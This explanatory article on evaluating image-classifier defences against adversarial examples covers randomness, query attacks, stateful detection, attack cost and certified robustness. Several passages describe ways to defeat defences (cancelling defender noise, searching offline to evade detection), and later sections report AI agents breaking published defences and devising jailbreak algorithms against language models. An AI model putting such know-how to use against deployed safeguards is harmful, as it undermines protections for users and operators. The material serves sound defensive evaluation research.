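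They then attacked both versions with PGD to see how much protection the randomness gave. With at least five noisy copies, fixed and random smoothing were about equally robust. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, also performed nearly the same with and without a fixed seed.

The gap between the fixed-seed and random versions was larger for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with a fixed seed and 88% with random noise. Switching between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the fully random version. An attacker can easily average over three known patterns, so the attack's poor handling of changing noise may explain much of the gap.

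Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can. A fixed seed also makes a defence easier to evaluate, since an evaluator can search small slices of the input space exhaustively. But fixing the seed removes the mathematical guarantee that randomised smoothing provides. The conclusion also may not carry over to RDG, because the three defences they tested also vote or remove noise, whereas RDG only moves pixels. With a fixed seed, RDG would become a known linear operation that an attacker could differentiate exactly.

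### How noise slows a query attack

Randomness has the opposite effect while the attacker is still searching. Qin and colleagues add fresh noise of size ν to each query, so the estimate compares two scores that differ partly by chance:

g(x) = u · [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ

The vectors v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random noise. The analysis shows that the ratio ν/μ determines how much the attack slows down. If the score changes roughly linearly, the noise in the difference is √2 · ν/μ times the signal. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, that factor is about 28, and the attacker would have to average about 800 pairs of queries to reduce the noise to the level of the signal. A larger probe lowers the ratio but makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

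On ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. The failure rate rose from 0% to 24.5% for NES and from 0% to 10.1% for Square Attack. Successful NES attacks also took about three times as many queries. In both cases, the attacker had tuned the probe size and the amount of averaging.

Averaging over repeated queries can help an attacker, but each step then takes more queries. On CIFAR-10, repeating each query ten times reduced the failure rate of NES from 48% to 34% when the query budget also grew tenfold, and successful attacks took four times as many queries. On ImageNet, with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17% but slightly increased that of NES, which had fewer queries left for steps.

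*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that slight noise also neutralised most of the eight query attacks tested. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hampers such attacks, and see this as a drawback for evaluators, who lose a useful way to detect misleading gradients.

Random noise makes a promising image harder to find, but once the attacker has one, fresh noise gives it another chance at every submission. An attacker with a private copy can cancel most of the noise during the search by using the same random numbers for both queries in a pair. The attacker then repeats this with several sets of random numbers to find an image that works on more than one set.

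### Searching offline and on a live service

Needing thousands of queries is less of an obstacle when the attacker can make them on a private copy, where a failed attempt uses a little computing time and nobody else sees it. The operator of a live service can charge for each query, limit how many a customer makes and look for signs of an attack.

Rate limits alone may do little to prevent an attack on a single image. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack that uses 20,000 queries per image takes about 11 minutes for one image and nearly eight days for 1,000.

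Detection can be a larger obstacle, because query attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes searching each account's query history for such runs, and measures success by how many accounts an attacker has to create. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes these systems as comparing each new query with stored ones, and rejecting it or banning the account if the similarity passes a threshold. One of them, *Blacklight* (2020), reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%. Repeated submissions of the same image should be especially easy to detect.

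*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that some attacks have since evaded Blacklight, and that harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger false alarms. Stateful detection also misses any search that sends no queries to the service.

How well an offline search works depends on how closely the attacker's copy matches the target. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that adversarial images made on a substitute network worked less well when the target applied its usual resizing and cropping, which many earlier tests had left out. An attacker with an inexact copy may therefore need some live queries to find out which images work.

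The round counts for FD would matter more if an attacker had the classifier and RDG but could test candidates against FD only through the live service. Each round would require one visible query, and a resistant image might need thousands. In the published experiment, however, every round could take place offline.

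## Judging a claim that a defence is too costly to attack

An attack can require many resources either because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and a reviewer has to work out which. Testing with an adaptive attack is not enough, since nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 had been tested this way by their own designers. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues still blame careless evaluation for slow progress on small perturbations.

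Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks, each of which would have exposed at least one faulty evaluation. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check. Five of the checks matter most for a stacked defence.

### Remove stages one at a time

The evaluator reruns the same attack with one stage removed. If the attack can't beat a stage that is known to be weak, the attack is faulty, and its failure against the whole stack is not evidence that the defence is robust.

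Qiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the random resizing stage of Xie and colleagues. BPDA combined with EOT beat that stage completely when it stood alone, but with FD in front, the combined attack's success rate was still below 10% after 50 rounds. Partial-gradient search, which ignores FD, reached 70% in as many rounds. FD therefore cannot account for most of the drop, and BPDA with EOT probably handled the resizing stage worse once FD was present.

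Removing a stage also shows what it contributes. If the measured cost stays the same without it, the defender can leave it out.

### Fix the random seed

The evaluator draws one set of random numbers, uses it for every run and gives it to the attacker. The random stage is then a fixed function, and the attack should succeed far more often. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. The evaluator then allows two sets, then three, then more, and the success rate should fall gradually.

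For FD+RDG, any difficulty that remains with a fixed seed comes from FD or from the classifier. If attacking three copies of FD still took thousands of rounds, the number of rounds would have little to do with random distortion. Qiu and colleagues do not report this test.

### Raise the perturbation limit until success is certain

If every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey, and no defence can do better than guessing. A targeted attack needs a larger limit. With a limit of 1, the attacker can substitute a real photograph of the target class, so the success rate should approach the defence's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that does much worse than this at either limit is faulty.

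Tramèr and colleagues found this sign in the evaluation of a defence built on generative models. On MNIST, the designers' attacks failed to reduce accuracy to 0% even with a perturbation limit of 0.5.

The success rate should also never fall as the perturbation limit grows, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The number of rounds needed should likewise not rise. Qiu and colleagues report their search at only one limit, so readers cannot check either trend.

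### Plot the success rate against the number of rounds

If the attack's success rate is still rising when the attack ends, the reported robustness depends on when the evaluator stopped. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks with good gradients usually level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Attacks that only query the model can take more than 100,000 queries, and one gradient attack needed a million iterations.

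Against FD+RDG, the search had reached 90% success by round 7,424 and was still at 90% at round 10,000. The beta model fitted earlier predicts about one more success between those rounds, and the two-group model about three. The search found none, which slightly favours the beta model, in which the last images take extremely long. For two and three copies of FD, the published table omits the success rate at round 10,000, so it is unclear whether the search had levelled off.

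A search that gets stuck also produces a flat curve, so while the plot can show that an attack stopped too early, it can't show that the attack was good.

### Compare the gradient attack with plain search

A gradient attack should succeed on nearly every image where a blind search succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the search succeeded. For a simple comparison, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

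Lucas and colleagues propose a more systematic search for deterministic defences, called a subspace grid sweep. Nobody can search all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so they pick between one and six directions and consider only perturbations that combine them. They then do three things within this small subspace:

1. Test every point on an evenly spaced grid. One direction gets 1,001 points, while six directions get 9 points each, or up to 9⁶ = 531,441 in total.
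2. Test the same number of random points, in case the grid misses something.
3. Run PGD, restricted to the same subspace.

They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence in which each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is accurate only over a very small distance. The table shows how many images each method broke, out of those broken by at least one method, with perturbations of length up to 0.5.

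| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-WTA | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the undefended network, ten runs of PGD found every vulnerable image. On k-WTA, a single run missed more than a third of the vulnerable images, and even twenty runs found fewer than the grid did. k-WTA had only made the harmful images harder to find by gradient, not removed them.

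Tramèr and colleagues had already confirmed this with a stronger attack, which averaged results from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. It reduced k-WTA's accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training. The attack used two million evaluations per image, which a reader might have called impractical beforehand.

Once the evaluator has fixed RDG's random numbers, a grid sweep could also help explain why BPDA and EOT did so much worse than partial-gradient search against FD+RDG. Random directions would rarely lead to a particular target label among 1,000, so it would make sense to include the direction from the original photograph to a candidate that nearly worked.

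### What a cost report should contain

Even when an attack passes these checks, a single figure for the compute it needs can be misleading. Readers need the compute per image at several success rates, because easy images may take a thousandth of the work of hard ones. It should be measured in gradient computations and forward passes, which stay comparable when hardware changes, and reported with the hardware and running time. Where a run was cut off, readers also need the number of images still unbroken.

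A report of the attacker's work at each depth should also give the defence's accuracy on ordinary images and its prediction time. A stage that doubles the attacker's work may not be worth adding if it also lowers that accuracy or slows down every prediction.

The table gives such a report for the FD experiments. As before, a round is assumed to be one gradient step averaged over 30 draws, followed by one test of the full pipeline.

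| Item | FD+RDG | FD×2+RDG | FD×3+RDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients per image for 10% ASR | 420 | 930 | 1,710 |
| Gradients per image for 50% ASR | 1,770 | 16,140 | over 300,000 |
| Gradients per image for 90% ASR | 222,720 | over 300,000 | over 300,000 |
| Test passes per image for 50% ASR | 59 | 538 | over 10,000 |
| ASR at the 10,000-round cut-off | 90% | **missing** (50 to 69%) | **missing** (30 to 49%) |
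| Hardware | four GTX 1080 Ti cards | same | same |
| Time for 10,000 rounds | 19 h 54 min | **missing** | **missing** |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 95% | **missing** | **missing** |
| Defender's running time per image | **missing** | **missing** | **missing** |
| Variation between repeated searches | **missing** | **missing** | **missing** |
| Success of winning images on fresh random draws | **missing** | **missing** | **missing** |

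Even the running time is less certain than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues give it for FD with random resizing. Applying it to RDG assumes that the two random stages take about equally long. They require a preprocessing function to use negligible computation, but the May paper doesn't measure how much it uses.

The table has fairly complete entries for the attacker with one copy of FD, but none for the defender with two or three copies.

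### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

The cost that protects a defender is that of the cheapest attack that works:

C* = min C(a), over all possible attacks a

An experiment measures C(a) for one attack, which gives an upper bound on C*, the minimum over all attacks. Showing that C* is high requires a proof that covers every attack. Repeated failures by skilled attackers are weaker evidence that it is high.

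A small amount of extra computation can greatly lower a defence's measured accuracy. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tested an adversarially trained k-WTA network with perturbations limited to 4/255. AutoAttack left 64.9% accuracy, and their own tool left 63.6% when each attack could spend at most a few seconds on an image. Raising the time limit to 30 seconds per image cut accuracy to 17.7%, although the close agreement between the two earlier results would have reassured most reviewers. The attack's total running time on a single graphics card rose from 100 minutes to 38 hours.

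Beyond images, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks also overcame most of twelve published defences for language models.

### Automating the design of attacks

An attack takes compute, and it also takes someone to study the defence and work out how to break it. Until recently, that person had to be an expert. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

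Yao and colleagues automated part of the work a year later. Their tool builds attacks only from components that people have supplied: an algorithm and its settings, a loss function, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. It first tries removing layers or approximating their gradients with BPDA. It then tests 64 combinations of the other components on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. On 10 of 24 defences, the resulting attacks succeeded on between 3% and 51% more of the images than AutoAttack did.

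They also compared the identity and two small trained networks as stand-ins for JPEG compression. The identity gave the strongest attack on all three defences that used JPEG. On one of them it left 9.6% accuracy, compared with 10.3% and 14.9% for the trained networks, which they think overfitted to limited data. For thermometer encoding, which the identity approximates badly, the larger network was much better, leaving 3.7% accuracy compared with 18.5% for the identity. The JPEG result is a further reason to expect that BPDA with the identity would work reasonably well for FD if the attacker kept RDG's true derivative.

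Language models can now take over more of the task, including reading the defender's code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course. An AI agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original value.

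In the March 2025 version, the best agent on published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. The researchers divided the work into four steps, which show where it got stuck:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
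| Carry out a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

When the agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a non-differentiable component with no obvious smooth version. One agent wrote a stand-in whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels, which was non-zero but gave no useful direction. Stages like FD therefore obstructed these agents, though a human expert would know to try the identity as the stand-in.

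The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. By July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the benchmark at a conference, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the published defences. A set of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These models are more than a year old, so the scores almost certainly understate what current models can do.

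More recent work suggests that agents can also improve on the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. If similar agents become good at attacking image defences, designing an attack may cost a few dollars where it once took an expert weeks, and compute will make up most of the remaining cost.

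### Cost as a security goal

Making an attack harder or more expensive can still be worthwhile. Many attackers have little money or skill, and many targets aren't worth much. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may give up if it takes a day of computing. A slow attack can also give the defender time to notice it and respond. Safes are rated on this principle, by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools.

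Security researchers already measure some AI safeguards by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models could be broken for under $300. For the other two, FAR.AI found no general method that cost less than an estimated $14,000. That figure needs the same caution as the round counts, because it reflects only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. But a difference this large under identical conditions is useful to anyone choosing between models.

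For a cost to deter an attacker, it has to exceed what a success is worth. An attacker who will take any image that works can stop early and move on to new photographs. The FD counts allow a rough estimate of the cost per success, assuming that successes fall evenly between the published points:

| Defence | Best point to stop | Rounds per success, including failures | Gradients per success |
|---|---|---|---|
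| FD+RDG | round 59 | 90 | 2,700 |
| FD×2+RDG | round 83 | 240 | 7,100 |
| FD×3+RDG | round 57 | 540 | 16,000 |

With two extra copies of FD, this attacker needs about six times as much computation for each success. That is still only about half of the 30,000 gradients that Athalye and colleagues' EOT attacks used on a single image. But the defence could deter someone who needs to succeed on one particular photograph that resists attack.

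The time an attack takes is a weak argument for a defence when the attacker can search on a private copy, because the defender gets no warning to respond to. A safe's rating is useful because a guard may arrive while the burglar is still drilling. Delay helps here only if the attacker has to use the live service, or if the defender changes the system often enough that adversarial images found earlier stop working.

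Attacks also get cheaper over time as hardware prices fall and methods improve, and anyone can use a published attack. Carlini and colleagues note that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A defender who relies on cost therefore needs the best known attack to cost several orders of magnitude more than an attacker could spend, and has to keep testing whether it still does.

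### Guarantees that do not depend on effort

Certified robustness, such as randomised smoothing provides with its vote over noisy copies, avoids this problem because it holds however long the attacker searches. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the guarantee of randomised smoothing as follows. If noise with standard deviation σ gives the most likely label with probability p_a and the runner-up with probability p_b, no perturbation shorter than R can change the result, where

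R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_a is 0.9 and p_b is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also be certified.

The system can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this chance at typically below 0.1% and says each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes. Here the defender must do this work, for every image that needs a certificate. Greater distances quickly become impractical to certify. With σ at 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 10,000 unanimous votes certify a distance of 1.6, and 100,000 certify only 1.9.

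Smoothing also reduces accuracy substantially. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives the accuracy of one strong ImageNet classifier as 88.6% without a defence. With a diffusion model as the denoiser, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* certified the correct label for 71% of images against perturbations of length up to 0.5, which is about 18 percentage points lower. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since raised certified accuracy by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. There is still a trade-off, because in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, taking five votes instead of one increased certified accuracy at distance zero but reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

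A length of 0.5 is also very short compared with the limit in the FD experiments, which corresponds to a length of about 22 for the 256 by 256 images that the diffusion model handles. With σ at 0.5, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify less than a tenth of that length.
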